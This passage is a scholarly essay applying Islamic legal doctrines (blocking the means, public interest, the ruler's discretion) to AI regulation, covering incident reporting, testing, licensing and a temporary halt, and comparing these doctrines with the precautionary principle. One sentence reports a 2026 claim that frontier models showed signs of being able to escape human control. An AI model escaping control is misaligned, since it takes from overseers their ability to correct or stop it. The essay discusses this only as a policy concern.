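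The Shafi'i jurist Ibn al-Rif'a (d. 1310) thought he had found the doctrine in al-Shafi'i's *al-Umm*. Al-Shafi'i says nobody may withhold surplus water from others, because doing so keeps them from pasture that God has made free to all. He adds that the paths to lawful and unlawful things resemble the things themselves. That wording is close to a Maliki's, but the case is weaker evidence than it seems. Herds cannot graze where they cannot drink, so withholding water is practically certain to keep them off the pasture. Al-Shafi'i and Malik disagreed about means whose results are less certain.

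The two schools clearly disagree about craftsmen's liability. Malikis make craftsmen liable for goods that customers leave with them, even without proof of fault, because a dishonest craftsman could steal an article by altering it until its owner no longer recognised it. To prevent such theft, the rule makes even honest craftsmen pay for losses that were not their fault. Al-Shafi'i held craftsmen responsible only for damage they had caused themselves.

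### Ibn Hazm's objection

Ibn Hazm (d. 1064) rejected the doctrine altogether in *al-Ihkam*, his work on legal theory. He argued that forbidding something out of suspicion, or for fear of what has not yet happened, is ruling by conjecture. The Qur'an says conjecture is no substitute for the truth (53:28), and it condemns people who call things lawful or unlawful on their own authority (16:116). He accepted the advice to avoid doubtful things as a counsel of piety, but held that no jurist could impose it.

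He added that if jurists could forbid lawful things because they might lead to unlawful ones, they would have to castrate men for fear of fornication and cut down vines for fear of wine. This is a good argument against an unlimited version of the doctrine, which Malikis do not defend. Al-Qarafi counted growing grapes among the things nobody forbids, and al-Shatibi disregarded rare harms.

Ibn Hazm's complaint about conjecture is harder to answer. Most jurists reply that courts already act on probable belief when they hear witnesses. Ibn Hazm accepted witnesses because scripture commands judges to hear them, but he found no such command to forbid a lawful act because of a prediction. His position follows from his school's refusal to extend the texts by analogy, so a jurist who accepts analogy has less reason to share it.

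Ibn Hazm, a fierce critic of blocking the means, still forbade some sales. In *al-Muhalla*, his main work on the rules of law, he forbade selling grapes to a buyer who was certain to make wine from them, or weapons to one who was certain to use them against Muslims. He based this on the Qur'an's command not to help others in sin (5:2). If a company knew that a customer wanted its AI system for fraud, the same reasoning would forbid the sale.

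### How much of the dispute is about words

Al-Qarafi thought his school's reputation was exaggerated. He wrote that Malikis block means more often than others do, but are not alone. *The Tenth Source* agrees, and argues that all jurists block a means that certainly or probably leads to a forbidden end, whatever they call the practice, and that they disagree only when the end follows frequently but not probably.

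That is true of the four main schools, though not of Ibn Hazm, who required certainty. The harms people fear from a new technology often fall in the disputed range, so jurists who accept the doctrine can still give opposite rulings on a product that 10% or 30% of its users abuse.

Malikis have also disagreed about which ends justify blocking a means. Ibn al-Arabi (d. 1148) held that jurists should block a means only when it leads to what a text specifically forbids. He used this to explain why a guardian may buy property from the orphan in his care, although he could easily cheat. The Qur'an permits guardians to mix their affairs with those of orphans and leaves the guardian answerable to God. *The Tenth Source* finds that other Maliki books extend the rule to whatever usually leads to harm, whether or not a text mentions that harm. No text mentions loss of control over a machine, so an opponent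 of frontier AI would need the broader view unless the jurist treated mass death as the forbidden end.

### Opening the means

Al-Qarafi insisted that the reasoning that forbids the means to something forbidden also makes the means to a duty obligatory. The Friday prayer is obligatory for men, so they must also walk to the mosque and stop trading in time to get there. Jurists call this opening the means (*fath al-dhara'i*). It also applies to whole communities, which must have enough people practising the crafts that civilised life depends on, though no particular person has to take one up.

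Opening the means can even make a forbidden thing lawful. Muslims normally may not give money to an enemy, because it strengthens him, but they may pay a ransom to free prisoners or pay off a hostile state they are too weak to resist. In each case the payment averts a greater harm than it causes, so jurists who use this argument must compare harms, as they do when choosing the lesser evil.

Writers sometimes confuse the two doctrines. Shamsuddin cites a 2016 ruling by the mufti's department of the Malaysian state of Pahang, which let workers shave their facial hair for safety, as an example of blocking the means. A beard can be dangerous because it can stop a breathing mask from sealing. But the ruling protects life by relaxing a restriction, so it is a better example of opening the means.

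Both doctrines can apply to the same activity. If advanced AI were the only way to cure a disease, a jurist who considered the cure a duty could argue that building the AI was also a duty. Another jurist who thought the AI would probably cause a disaster could argue for blocking it. Classifying the AI as a means would not settle their disagreement, because they would still have to establish how likely each result was and how much it mattered.

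### The charge of overuse

The doctrine is easy to abuse because nearly everything can lead to something bad. Shamsuddin reports that Egypt's official fatwa house, Dar al-Ifta, warned in 2012 that excessive use could make people give up acts that are permitted, recommended or even obligatory. Dar al-Ifta advised muftis to weigh an act's benefits against its harms before forbidding it.

The Taliban's destruction of the giant Buddha statues of Bamiyan in 2001 shows how far the argument can go. According to Salleh and colleagues, the Taliban defended it as blocking the means to unbelief. They reply that earlier Muslim rulers had left such monuments alone, and they argue against the destruction with the doctrine's own proof text, the verse against insulting other people's gods. Afghanistan had not had a Buddhist community for centuries, so the link between the statues and idol worship was remote,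 while the anger of Buddhists elsewhere was easy to foresee.

Critics object above all to the use of blocking the means against women. In *Speaking in God's Name* (2001), Khaled Abou El Fadl, a professor of Islamic law in Los Angeles, examined rulings by Saudi Arabia's official jurists. He argued that the jurists asserted the danger of sexual temptation without proving it, and that they put the burden of controlling what men might do on women.

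Two Malaysian rulings are open to the same objection. Mufti Pahang's *Hukum Isteri buat live tiktok* (2023) forbids a wife to broadcast live on TikTok if people fear that the content will arouse men and harm her and her family, even when she is fully covered. The Federal Territories Mufti office used the doctrine against women who promote cosmetics through excessive make-up tutorials, since viewers might be drawn to their faces.

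A defender could reply that the doctrine has always restricted innocent people because of what others might do, as when Muslims had to stop saying *ra'ina*. But those Muslims received a substitute word and lost nothing, while a woman who gives up broadcasting may lose her income. The comparison would be fairer if the ruling offered her another way to earn it, or if the jurist had first considered asking men to look away, which the Qur'an already tells them to do (24:30).

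Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving is a rare case in which a government publicly abandoned a blocking-the-means argument. In 1990 the leading Saudi jurist Abd al-Aziz ibn Baz defended the ban by arguing that driving would lead to forbidden contact between women and men. According to the royal decree that ended the ban in 2017, most of the kingdom's senior scholars considered driving permissible in principle, and the remaining objections were about blocking possible means and did not reach certainty or preponderant belief. Scripture had not changed, but the state now required a stronger link between driving and forbidden contact than Ibn Baz had.

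Jurists who defend the doctrine usually answer the charge of overuse by setting limits. The Academy accepted blocking the means in 1995, but only where the harm outweighs any benefit. The Tunisian jurist Ibn Ashur (d. 1973) also considered how much the community needed the means and whether it could get the same benefit another way. Ibn al-Arabi's rule about guardians adds a further limit. On his reasoning, a jurist should not block a means when God has trusted the person to use it properly. He applied the rule to women too, because the law accepts a woman's word on matters such as whether her waiting period has ended, even though marriages and lineages depend on it and she might lie.

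Saudi limits on the number of pilgrims to Mecca meet these conditions well. The pilgrimage is a duty for those who can make it, so the restriction is a serious religious burden. But pilgrims had died in the crush at the pillars where they throw stones, so the authorities had evidence linking crowding to deaths. They also reduced the burden by giving priority to people who had never been.

### FaceApp and TikTok

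FaceApp is a phone app that uses AI to make a person in a photograph look older, younger or like the opposite sex. The Star's *FT Mufti* (2020) reported that in July 2020 the Federal Territories mufti's office told Muslims not to alter pictures of their faces with it and share them.

The ruling itself, the Federal Territories Mufti office's *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 524*, gives several reasons. A picture that changes someone's sex confuses viewers about who the person is and dishonours the person shown. Making a face look younger deceives people, and making it look older resembles claiming to know the future. The office also invokes blocking the means, because people who change their sex in a picture as a joke might later imitate the opposite sex in real life.

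The ruling does not estimate how often this happens or mention anyone it has happened to. Al-Shatibi would have wanted to know whether the result was certain, probable, frequent or rare. If most people who try the filter laugh and forget about it, the result is rare, and he would not have prohibited the app. The office declares that FaceApp has no benefit, which leaves nothing to weigh against even a small risk, but users who find the app amusing would disagree.

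The office argues more convincingly when it notes that people can alter and publish someone else's photograph without permission. That harms an identifiable person, so the argument doesn't depend on predicting what a joke will lead to. It would justify requiring consent, but not banning people from editing their own faces.

The office's 2020 ruling on TikTok is milder. As quoted in Ghazali and Adnan (2022), *Garis Panduan Penggunaan Aplikasi TikTok*, it permits the use of any social media app for beneficial purposes, but describes TikTok as "better left" under the doctrine of blocking the means. Shamsuddin lists the same ruling as a prohibition. The office had complained about a similar misreading in 2016, when it denied having declared the mobile game Pokémon Go forbidden and said it had only told people to avoid the game if the harm outweighed the benefit (Malay Mail, 2016).

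Ghazali and Adnan object that the office considered only lip-syncing and dancing. They note that people also use TikTok to sell goods, teach and preach, and they mention an English teacher with 62,700 followers. They cite Dar al-Ifta as allowing any use that does not conflict with Islamic teaching. Their proposal is more precise than a ruling on the whole app. Users who suffer real harm, such as from bullying or the theft of personal data, would have to delete it, and others could keep it if they choose decent content and limit their time.

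A seminary in Karachi took the opposite view. Islam Insight's *Fatwa*, an English translation of the seminary's answer, calls using TikTok absolutely forbidden because anyone who uses it will inevitably sin. This reasoning puts the app in al-Shatibi's class of certain harm, along with the well behind a dark door. But a single teacher who posts only grammar lessons would disprove the claim that every user sins, unless filming a person is itself a sin, as some jurists hold.

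Jurists in Karachi, Kuala Lumpur and Cairo therefore treated TikTok as forbidden, inadvisable and permitted, respectively. They disagreed partly because they were judging different things. The app as a whole is like a vineyard, which produces both raisins and wine, while a particular dance video is more like a sale of grapes to a winemaker. A jurist who rules on the whole app because of the dance videos has to show that they outweigh everything else people do with the app, which had 689 million users in 2020.

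## Public interest and the ruler's discretion as grounds for regulating AI

When muftis disagree about an app, each user can choose whose opinion to follow. A government that bans the app takes that choice away, so it needs legal authority of its own. Jurists usually look for this authority in public interest (*maslaha*) and in sharia-based governance (*siyasa shar'iyya*), the ruler's discretion to make rules for public welfare within the limits of the sharia.

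### Three kinds of public interest

Al-Ghazali used the term "public interest" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech, where it can cover almost anything useful to the public. According to Makdisi, in *Hard Cases and Human Judgment In Islamic and Common Law*, he meant protecting the five interests that the law itself aims to protect, and he did not let jurists add aims of their own.

Jurists sort benefits by how the texts treat them. The texts endorse some, such as protecting the intellect, as the ban on wine shows. A ruler who bans a new narcotic is therefore pursuing an endorsed benefit.

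The texts reject other claimed public interests. A ruler once broke the Ramadan fast in a way that obliged him to free a slave. A jurist told him to fast for two months instead, because a king could free slaves without noticing the cost. Al-Ghazali condemned this advice because the texts had already fixed the penalty, even though the long fast may well have been the better deterrent. He feared that rulers would stop trusting scholars who altered the law to suit circumstances.

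Unrestricted public interest (*maslaha mursala*) covers benefits that no text specifically endorses or rejects. For example, after many people who knew the Qur'an by heart had died in battle, the caliph Abu Bakr had it collected in one volume, though no text required this. Most rules on AI would rest on this kind of benefit, because no verse or hadith mentions training runs or safety tests. According to a review by Shah (2019), *Sharia and the Concept of Benefit* places limits on such interests, including that they must not contradict a text, exclude a better interest, or lead to an equal or larger harm.

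### How far public interest can go

Malik relied freely on unrestricted public interest. Qomariyah (1994), in *Al-Ghazālī's Theory of Munasaba*, notes that he did so in his fatwas before jurists had a technical name for it. By al-Ghazali's account, Malik let officials beat a man accused of theft. Al-Ghazali objected that the accused might be innocent, and that torturing an innocent man was worse than losing a deterrent. Both jurists appealed to public interest, so settling the question required comparing the two harms.

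Al-Ghazali accepted an unrestricted interest only if it was essential, certain and universal. Al-Shatibi's conditions were less strict. The interest had to fit the general aims of the law, and it had to either protect something essential or relieve serious hardship. It also had to concern matters whose reasons people can understand, which excludes worship. When towns in Muslim Spain needed money to repair their walls, al-Shatibi's teacher Ibn Lubb ruled that the authorities could not tax people for it, because the law recognised no such tax. Al-Shatibi allowed the tax because the towns needed the walls for their defence. Mtupah (1990), in *The Theory of al-Masalih al-Mursalah in Islamic Law*, thinks that al-Shatibi probably did more for the theory than anyone else.

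Al-Tufi went furthest, reading the no-harm hadith as making people's interests the supreme principle in worldly matters. He held that those interests should qualify a text or a consensus if applying it would damage them. He maintained that this only clarified which cases the text covered and did not cancel it. In matters of worship, he deferred to the texts. Makdisi calls his position an extreme exception, though modern reformers have drawn on it heavily.

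Regulating AI seldom requires al-Tufi's theory of public interest. The usual obstacles are general rights, such as an owner's right to use his property, and even al-Shatibi's version allows a ruler to limit those. Al-Tufi's theory is most useful when a government wants to do something that a text forbids, such as spying on its people, and people have more reason to fear these measures than others.

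### The captives and the boat

Al-Ghazali explained his conditions through cases in which people can save themselves only by killing someone innocent.

| Case | May they kill? | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy army advances behind Muslim captives and will slaughter all the Muslims unless they fight back | Yes | None |
| An enemy in a fortress uses a Muslim captive as a shield | No | Essential, certain |
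| A boat will sink unless the passengers throw one of their number overboard | No | Universal |
| A starving group can survive by eating one of its members | No | Universal |

In the first case, if the army holds back, the enemy will kill everyone, probably including the captives. No text mentions this situation, but al-Ghazali thought the law as a whole plainly aims to keep killing to a minimum. An opponent could cite two verses that forbid killing believers (4:93 and 6:151). Al-Ghazali answered that the survival of the whole community justified an exception to them.

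The attack on the fortress is not justified, because the Muslims can leave the fortress alone and might not capture it even if they kill the captive.

The hardest case is a boat with ten people aboard, where throwing one into the sea would save the other nine. Jurists let passengers throw cargo overboard, but al-Ghazali rejected sacrificing a passenger for two reasons. First, the passengers are only a limited number of people, and he reported a consensus that the many do not take priority over the few. Second, nothing marks out one passenger as the person who should die. They could draw lots, but he found no basis in the law for choosing a victim that way.

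Western courts have disagreed about whether people in danger may kill some to save the rest. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), an American court would have excused sailors for throwing passengers overboard if they had chosen the victims fairly. In *Queen v. Dudley* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a boy. Makdisi likens al-Ghazali's position to the English court's.

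### What the conditions demand of emergency powers

Suppose a government wants the power to seize data centres and switch off AI systems without going to court first.

To show that the interest is essential, a government would have to identify a threat to life or to another of the five interests. Wanting to keep up with foreign competitors would not qualify. The government would also have to explain why its ordinary powers were insufficient, just as an army cannot claim necessity if it can walk away from a fortress.

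Certainty is the most demanding condition because it applies twice. The government must know that the disaster will come if it does nothing, and that the shutdown will prevent it. Suppose experts put the chance of disaster at 90%, but copies of the system are running abroad and a national shutdown has only an even chance of working. The shutdown would cut the danger to 45%. Many officials would accept that, but in al-Ghazali's terms it is closer to his case of the fortress than to his case of the advancing army. In the same discussion, he softened the condition slightly by accepting a belief close to certainty when the danger was grave and threatened everyone. This is one of the clearest signs in the classical texts that a graver harm needs a little less proof, though it falls far short of allowing action on a 5% chance.

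The universal condition requires a threat to the community as a whole. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would qualify, but an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people in one city might not, because al-Ghazali could class the victims as a limited number, like the passengers in the boat. Al-Shatibi's version avoids this result, which is difficult to accept.

However, al-Ghazali devised these cases to decide when people may kill, whereas seizing a data centre costs its owner only money. He seems to have required less when only property was at stake. He let the ruler tax the rich for fear that an enemy might invade, if the treasury was empty and the soldiers would otherwise leave to earn a living. A strict reader could still insist on all three conditions, since al-Ghazali stated them for unrestricted interests in general. But the tax ruling makes it more reasonable to demand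 near-certainty only for powers that endanger lives, such as cutting electricity to a district with hospitals to stop a machine.

### What a ruler may add to the law

Sharia-based governance gives the ruler a more ordinary way to act on public interest. The Tunisian jurist Muhammad Bayram (d. 1800) collected the main arguments for it in a treatise, which van der Haven (2006) translates in *The Bey, the mufti and the scattered pearls*. Much of the treatise repeats older works, and its opening paragraphs are almost identical to ones in a fifteenth-century manual for judges and in a treatise by the Ottoman jurist Dede Efendi.

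Bayram takes his definition of governance from the Hanbali jurist Ibn Aqil (d. 1119), who described it as policy that brings people closer to righteousness and keeps them from corruption, even if neither the Prophet nor revelation laid it down. A Shafi'i had told Ibn Aqil that only what agreed with the law counted as governance. Ibn Aqil replied that this was right if it meant that a ruler must not contradict the texts, but wrong, and an insult to the Prophet's companions, if it meant that a ruler could do only what the texts spelled out. The companions had burned variant copies of the Qur'an, for instance, because they judged this to be in the community's interest.

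Ibn Taymiyya allowed people to use reason to identify new benefits as long as nothing in the sources contradicted them. Ibn al-Qayyim argued that wherever the signs of justice are clear, God's law is there too. This gives a conscientious ruler room to deal with new problems, but it is dangerous because most rulers think their own policies are just.

Article 58 of the Mecelle limits the ruler's power over his subjects by making it depend on their welfare. Jurists trace the idea to al-Shafi'i, who compared a ruler to the guardian of an orphan. A guardian may sell the orphan's land to pay for food, but not to do a friend a favour. Similarly, a ruler would exceed his authority if he let one AI company ignore the rules because its owner was his cousin.

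Bayram also explains how a ruler's powers exceed a judge's. A judge waits for someone to bring a claim and present evidence, whereas a ruler may begin an investigation himself, weigh circumstantial evidence and call witnesses. He may also question craftsmen about their trade even if a judge could not accept them as witnesses. These powers suit an AI regulator, who would have to inspect companies before anyone had sued them and would depend on engineers to explain what they had built.

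### A regulation compared with a fatwa

A mufti who forbids training large models is giving his opinion that God's law prohibits it. A ruler can require a licence for it without deciding whether it is prohibited, and even if he thinks it is lawful, as governments do with driving. A developer who then trains a model without a licence does wrong by disobeying a legitimate order. Ibn Taymiyya based the duty of obedience on the Qur'an (4:59), and jurists agree that this duty ends when a ruler commands a sin.

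Egypt used this kind of authority in 1931, when it told its courts not to hear disputed marriage claims unless the couple had an official document. An unregistered marriage could still be religiously valid, but a wife could no longer rely on a court to recognise it. Parliament could later repeal the rule without changing anyone's view of marriage. The same flexibility is useful for regulating AI, because a rule that made sense for one generation of systems may be pointless for the next.

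The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, whose governments do not claim authority under the sharia. Muslims there can use the same reasoning to decide which laws to support. The Egyptian jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi (1926–2022), one of the best-known muftis of his time, allowed Muslims in Western countries to take part in politics. Shaham reports that al-Qaradawi considered it a duty if they could not otherwise protect their interests.

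### Incident reporting

Governments could require developers to report serious accidents and near misses. Reports would help protect life and property, because the authorities would learn of dangers while they were still small. The rule might infringe a company's right to its trade secrets and the privacy of users whose conversations appear in a report.

Voluntary reporting would be a milder measure, but a company may benefit from not reporting an accident. Malikis made craftsmen liable for lost goods for a similar reason, since customers could not see what happened in the workshop. Regulators could protect privacy by letting companies remove names from their reports.

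AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover incident reporting, transparency and safety frameworks. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

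This is the easiest measure to justify, partly because it produces the evidence the others need. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed. California's law is meant to ease this dilemma by generating information about the risks. For a jurist, a record of incidents could turn a slight supposition into preponderant belief, or show there was little to fear.

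### Testing before release

A government might forbid companies to release a powerful model until independent testers have checked whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The public interest is again the protection of life. The rule restricts the owner's right to sell a lawful product and delays the benefits to customers who would have used the model harmlessly.

A ruler may inspect lawful things, so the presumption of permissibility is not a serious obstacle to regulating AI. Medieval market inspectors checked weights and food without presuming that every trader was a cheat. A rule requiring companies to prove their models completely safe would be harder to defend, because the inspectors did not require bakers to prove the same of their bread.

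Voluntary testing is the obvious lesser measure. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. Such a framework may be enough if every important developer takes part. It fails if the most reckless developer, the one the public most needs tested, stays out.

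In December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, raised a different objection, warning that a British law could cut the country off from technology developed overseas (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). In the jurists' terms, he was saying that the rule might cause a larger harm than it removed. The argument is good for a small market if developers really would leave, but much weaker for the United States, where many of them are based.

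### Licensing large training runs

Testing before release comes too late if a system does harm during training or while only its developer is using it. A licence would let the government set conditions before training began. It would also restrict property and trade more than testing does, because developers couldn't start work without one.

Opponents of regulation could cite a hadith about prices. When prices rose in Medina, people asked the Prophet to fix them, and he refused, saying that God sets prices and that he did not want to meet God having wronged anyone in life or property. Many jurists took this as a warning against interfering in markets. Ibn Taymiyya thought the warning applied when prices rose naturally, and that rulers could step in when traders exploited people's need. Al-Qaradawi similarly allowed the state to regulate wages and rents in the interest of justice.

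The licensing of physicians is a closer precedent. In 931 the caliph al-Muqtadir learned that a physician's mistake had killed a man in Baghdad. He barred physicians from practising until the court doctor Sinan ibn Thabit had examined them, and more than 800 came forward. The order restricted competent physicians too, but only until they passed. The comparison with AI is weaker because a patient had already died and Sinan knew what a good physician should be able to do, while nobody has comparable experience of a model that does not exist yet.

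Requiring developers to notify the government of large training runs would be a lesser measure than licensing, and probably the right one until officials know which conditions to impose. Once testers find dangerous abilities in existing models, the case for licensing larger ones becomes much stronger. The threshold should be high enough to exempt universities and small companies.

Licensing may also leave a few companies in control of the market. Ibn Taymiyya considered a similar case, in which only certain people could sell food, and concluded that the ruler had to control their prices. By his reasoning, a government that licensed only three AI companies would have to keep them from overcharging.

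### A temporary halt

A halt to frontier AI development would aim to protect the most serious interest, the survival of the community, but it would also do the most damage to lawful work. Employees could lose their jobs, and patients might wait longer for treatments.

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic suggested a global pause in AI development, saying that the latest models were beginning to show signs that they could escape human control (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down (Daily Sabah, *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future*, 2026). A court could give such statements some weight, but Article 78 of the Mecelle limits the effect of an admission to the person who makes it. Under this rule, Anthropic's warning about its own models is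 a reason to restrict Anthropic, but a government that wanted to stop Anthropic's competitors would need independent evidence.

The company also said that if it stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) adds that a real pause would need several major companies in several countries to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. This bears on the second part of al-Ghazali's test, which requires that the measure actually avert the danger. A national halt would probably fail that requirement. A verified international halt might meet it, but its supporters would still have to show that disaster was close to certain without it. Al-Shatibi's version is easier to satisfy, because it requires the halt to protect something essential and fit the aims of the law. A jurist who followed him would still have to consider whether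 a milder measure would work.

One candidate is a bill that a California legislator introduced in December 2026. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and make companies wait before using new models for AI research. Mowshowitz supports it, but says that a year earlier he would have worried too much about officials applying it badly or too aggressively. If limits of this kind slowed development enough for safety work to catch up, a full halt would be excessive.

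A halt based on necessity must also end when the necessity does. The government should announce in advance what would end the halt, such as a reliable way to test whether a system will obey its operators. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls instead for a prohibition, without waiting for another warning. To justify a prohibition, a jurist would need to believe superintelligent AI was too dangerous to build under any conditions people could realistically meet.

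### When public interest excuses too much

Qomariyah identifies fear of arbitrary rulings as the main reason jurists opposed wide use of public interest. A story in Bayram's treatise shows why they were afraid. Nasr ibn al-Hajjaj, a young man in Medina, had done nothing wrong, but his looks attracted women. The caliph Umar had Nasr's head shaved, and when this made him even more handsome, took the harsher step of exiling him. The story may not be historical, but Bayram presents it as an example of good governance.

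The ruler's additional powers are open to worse abuse. Bayram lets the ruler hold a suspect for a month or more during an investigation, beat the suspect as discipline, and threaten him with death for a crime that does not carry the death penalty. A government could defend each of these as protecting the public. The judges in *Queen v. Dudley* saw the same danger in pleas of necessity and asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" They did not want to leave the decision to the person who stood to gain from it.

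AI gives governments new occasions to claim that they are acting in the public interest. Officials could demand access to everyone's conversations with chatbots to catch terrorists, or make developers block criticism of the government as a threat to public order. If companies needed a licence to train models, officials could threaten to revoke it from any company that refused.

The texts give some grounds for opposing surveillance. The Qur'an forbids spying (49:12). In a well-known story, the caliph Umar climbed over a wall and found a man drinking wine. The man admitted his sin but said Umar had committed three: spying, not using the door and entering without a greeting. Umar let him go.

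Al-Mawardi (d. 1058), a Shafi'i judge who wrote the classic manual of government, allowed an official to spy only if someone trustworthy had reported that a person was about to commit a grave and irreversible wrong, such as murder. By that standard, officials could read the messages of an AI company's customer whom a credible witness accused of building a biological weapon, but they could not search everyone's messages to find such a customer. Fear of a catastrophe would not be enough, because the exception requires evidence as well as grave harm.

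Censorship is harder to oppose on these grounds, because many classical jurists expected rulers to suppress heresy. A jurist today could still argue that Muslims have a duty to forbid wrong, which they cannot carry out if the ruler decides what they may say about him.

### Consultation, review and maxims

Defenders of state discretion reply that a ruler must consult. The Qur'an praises people who conduct their affairs by consultation (42:38), but jurists have disagreed about whether the ruler must follow the advice he receives. Al-Qaradawi considered democracy a duty because he thought it was the only way to secure consultation and prevent tyranny in modern conditions. Consultation on AI rules should include people who stand to lose, as well as engineers and company directors.

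A second safeguard is review by someone other than the official who made the decision. Early Muslim rulers held sessions to hear grievances, including complaints against officials. Bayram credits the caliph Abd al-Malik (d. 705) with setting aside a day for them and passing difficult cases to a judge. A court can apply Article 58 only if the government gives its reasons, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a rule serves public welfare.

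Judges may still defer too readily. In 1996 Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court upheld a ministerial ban on face veils in state schools, reasoning that the ruler could settle questions that no definitive text resolved. The court gave reasons to the father who had challenged the ban on behalf of his two daughters, but it left the state most of its discretion. A court that knew little about AI would probably be at least as reluctant to overrule a ministry.

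Legal maxims offer a third check. Shaham's study of al-Qaradawi's fatwas suggests that he used them to constrain appeals to public interest, especially in politics, where texts are few. Al-Qaradawi held that an unrestricted interest was void if it contradicted a clear text or a definitive maxim. He also taught that people must not give up a secure benefit for fear of an imagined harm, and that a permission based on necessity must go no further than the necessity requires. An official who wanted to halt AI development would have to address each of these points.

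Al-Qaradawi's own rulings show how much the maxims leave to the jurist's judgment. He let Muslims sit in Western parliaments but told Palestinian citizens of Israel not to sit in the Knesset, because he thought the harm of recognising the state outweighed the benefit. The Qur'an allows a Muslim man to marry a Christian or Jewish woman (5:5), yet al-Qaradawi forbade such marriages under modern conditions except in real need, because the wife might raise the children in her own religion. He also defended Palestinian suicide attacks that killed Israeli civilians, using the maxim that necessity permits forbidden things to set aside the law's protection of noncombatants.

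Shaham traces many of these differences to al-Qaradawi's reading of the facts. When Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo Accords in 1993, Ibn Baz accepted the agreement, citing a verse that tells Muslims to incline to peace if their enemies do (8:61). Al-Qaradawi denied that Israel was inclined to peace, though he did not dispute the verse.

Two jurists could disagree in the same way about a halt to AI, one convinced that the newest systems were slipping out of control and the other that companies were exaggerating. Independent test results and incident reports might resolve the disagreement where more maxims would not, provided that the government published them and did not choose which ones the jurists saw.

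## Blocking the means compared with the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is environmental law's rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Several Muslim writers treat blocking the means as an older name for the same idea. If they are right, a jurist could restrict a new technology on much weaker evidence than the schools of Islamic law have usually required.

### The weak form and the strong form

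IISD's *The Precautionary Principle*, a briefing from a sustainable development research institute, traces the principle to a Swedish environmental law of 1969. That law let the authorities step in on the mere risk of an environmental hazard and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to continue the activity. Other European countries followed, and the principle is now part of European Union law.

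Supporters of the precautionary principle point to cases in which governments waited too long. One example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* is asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger to people's lungs because scientists had not proved the causal link, and by the time they had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The usual weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. They may still delay for other reasons, so a government that rejects a measure because it costs too much has not broken the rule.

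The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. The threat need not be serious or irreversible. Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The process must be open and democratic and include the people who might be harmed.

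The precautionary principle's legal force is unsettled. According to IISD, some governments prefer to call it an "approach" because that word carries less legal weight, and courts that mention it have avoided basing decisions on it.

### The four parts

Blocking the means has the four parts that the philosopher Per Sandin found in most versions of the precautionary principle: a threat, uncertainty about it, a response, and a command that makes the response more or less binding.

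| Part | Rio | Wingspread | Blocking the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to health or the environment | Anything forbidden, whether a sin or an injury |
| Uncertainty | Science has not fully confirmed the threat | Cause and effect are not fully established | Most jurists want preponderant belief, and some accept frequent harm |
| Response | Cost-effective measures | Precautions, chosen after looking at every alternative | A ban on the act |
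| How binding | States may not plead uncertainty, but act within their capabilities | Precautions "should be taken" | A religious duty for those who accept the ruling, enforceable only through a court or statute |

The resemblance is real. All three rules can restrict a lawful activity before it has hurt anybody, and none of them requires bad intentions.

The responses differ more than the table suggests, because precautions come in many strengths. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American law professor Cass Sunstein describes versions of the principle that require a margin of safety, the best available technology or a complete prohibition. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm would justify more research, stronger evidence would justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence would justify controls. A jurist who blocks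 a means can usually only declare the act forbidden. Milder measures, such as a duty to report accidents, fit more easily under the ruler's discretion.

### Are they the same?

In *Sustainable Development* (2018), an article in a Malaysian law journal, the Nigerian scholar Hakeem Ijaiya derives the Islamic form of the precautionary principle from blocking the means. He cites as evidence the verse about *ra'ina* and the Prophet's ban on gifts from borrowers, but neither case involved much doubt about how the harm would occur.

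Wan Hassan and Md Noor (2025), in *Application of Sadd al-Dhara'i' Theory in Curbing the Climate Change*, also treat blocking the means as a precautionary principle. They apply it to logging and pollution in Malaysia, which lost more than 2.7 million hectares of forest between 2001 and 2020. In 2019, more than 4,000 people were sent for medical treatment after toxic waste in the Kim Kim river gave off gases. These are strong reasons to act, but the danger of dumping chemicals in a river is already known, so forbidding it doesn't require a special rule about uncertainty. Wan Hassan and Md Noor are therefore using blocking the means as a principle of prevention, which is what environmental lawyers call action against known dangers. IISD gives limits on car exhaust as an example of prevention.

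Malaysian researchers Hasim, Amin and colleagues came closer to real precaution in *Prinsip Berjaga-jaga (Precautionary Principle) dalam Melindungi Alam Sekitar Akibat Bioteknologi Moden* (2021). They held discussions with 26 biotechnology experts, including scientists, officials and religious advisers. The panel accepted a version of the Rio principle that applies even when harm is unlikely. There must be a good reason to think that harm may occur, though a plausible hypothesis can be enough, and the scientific assessment must be too uncertain for anyone to judge the risk with confidence.

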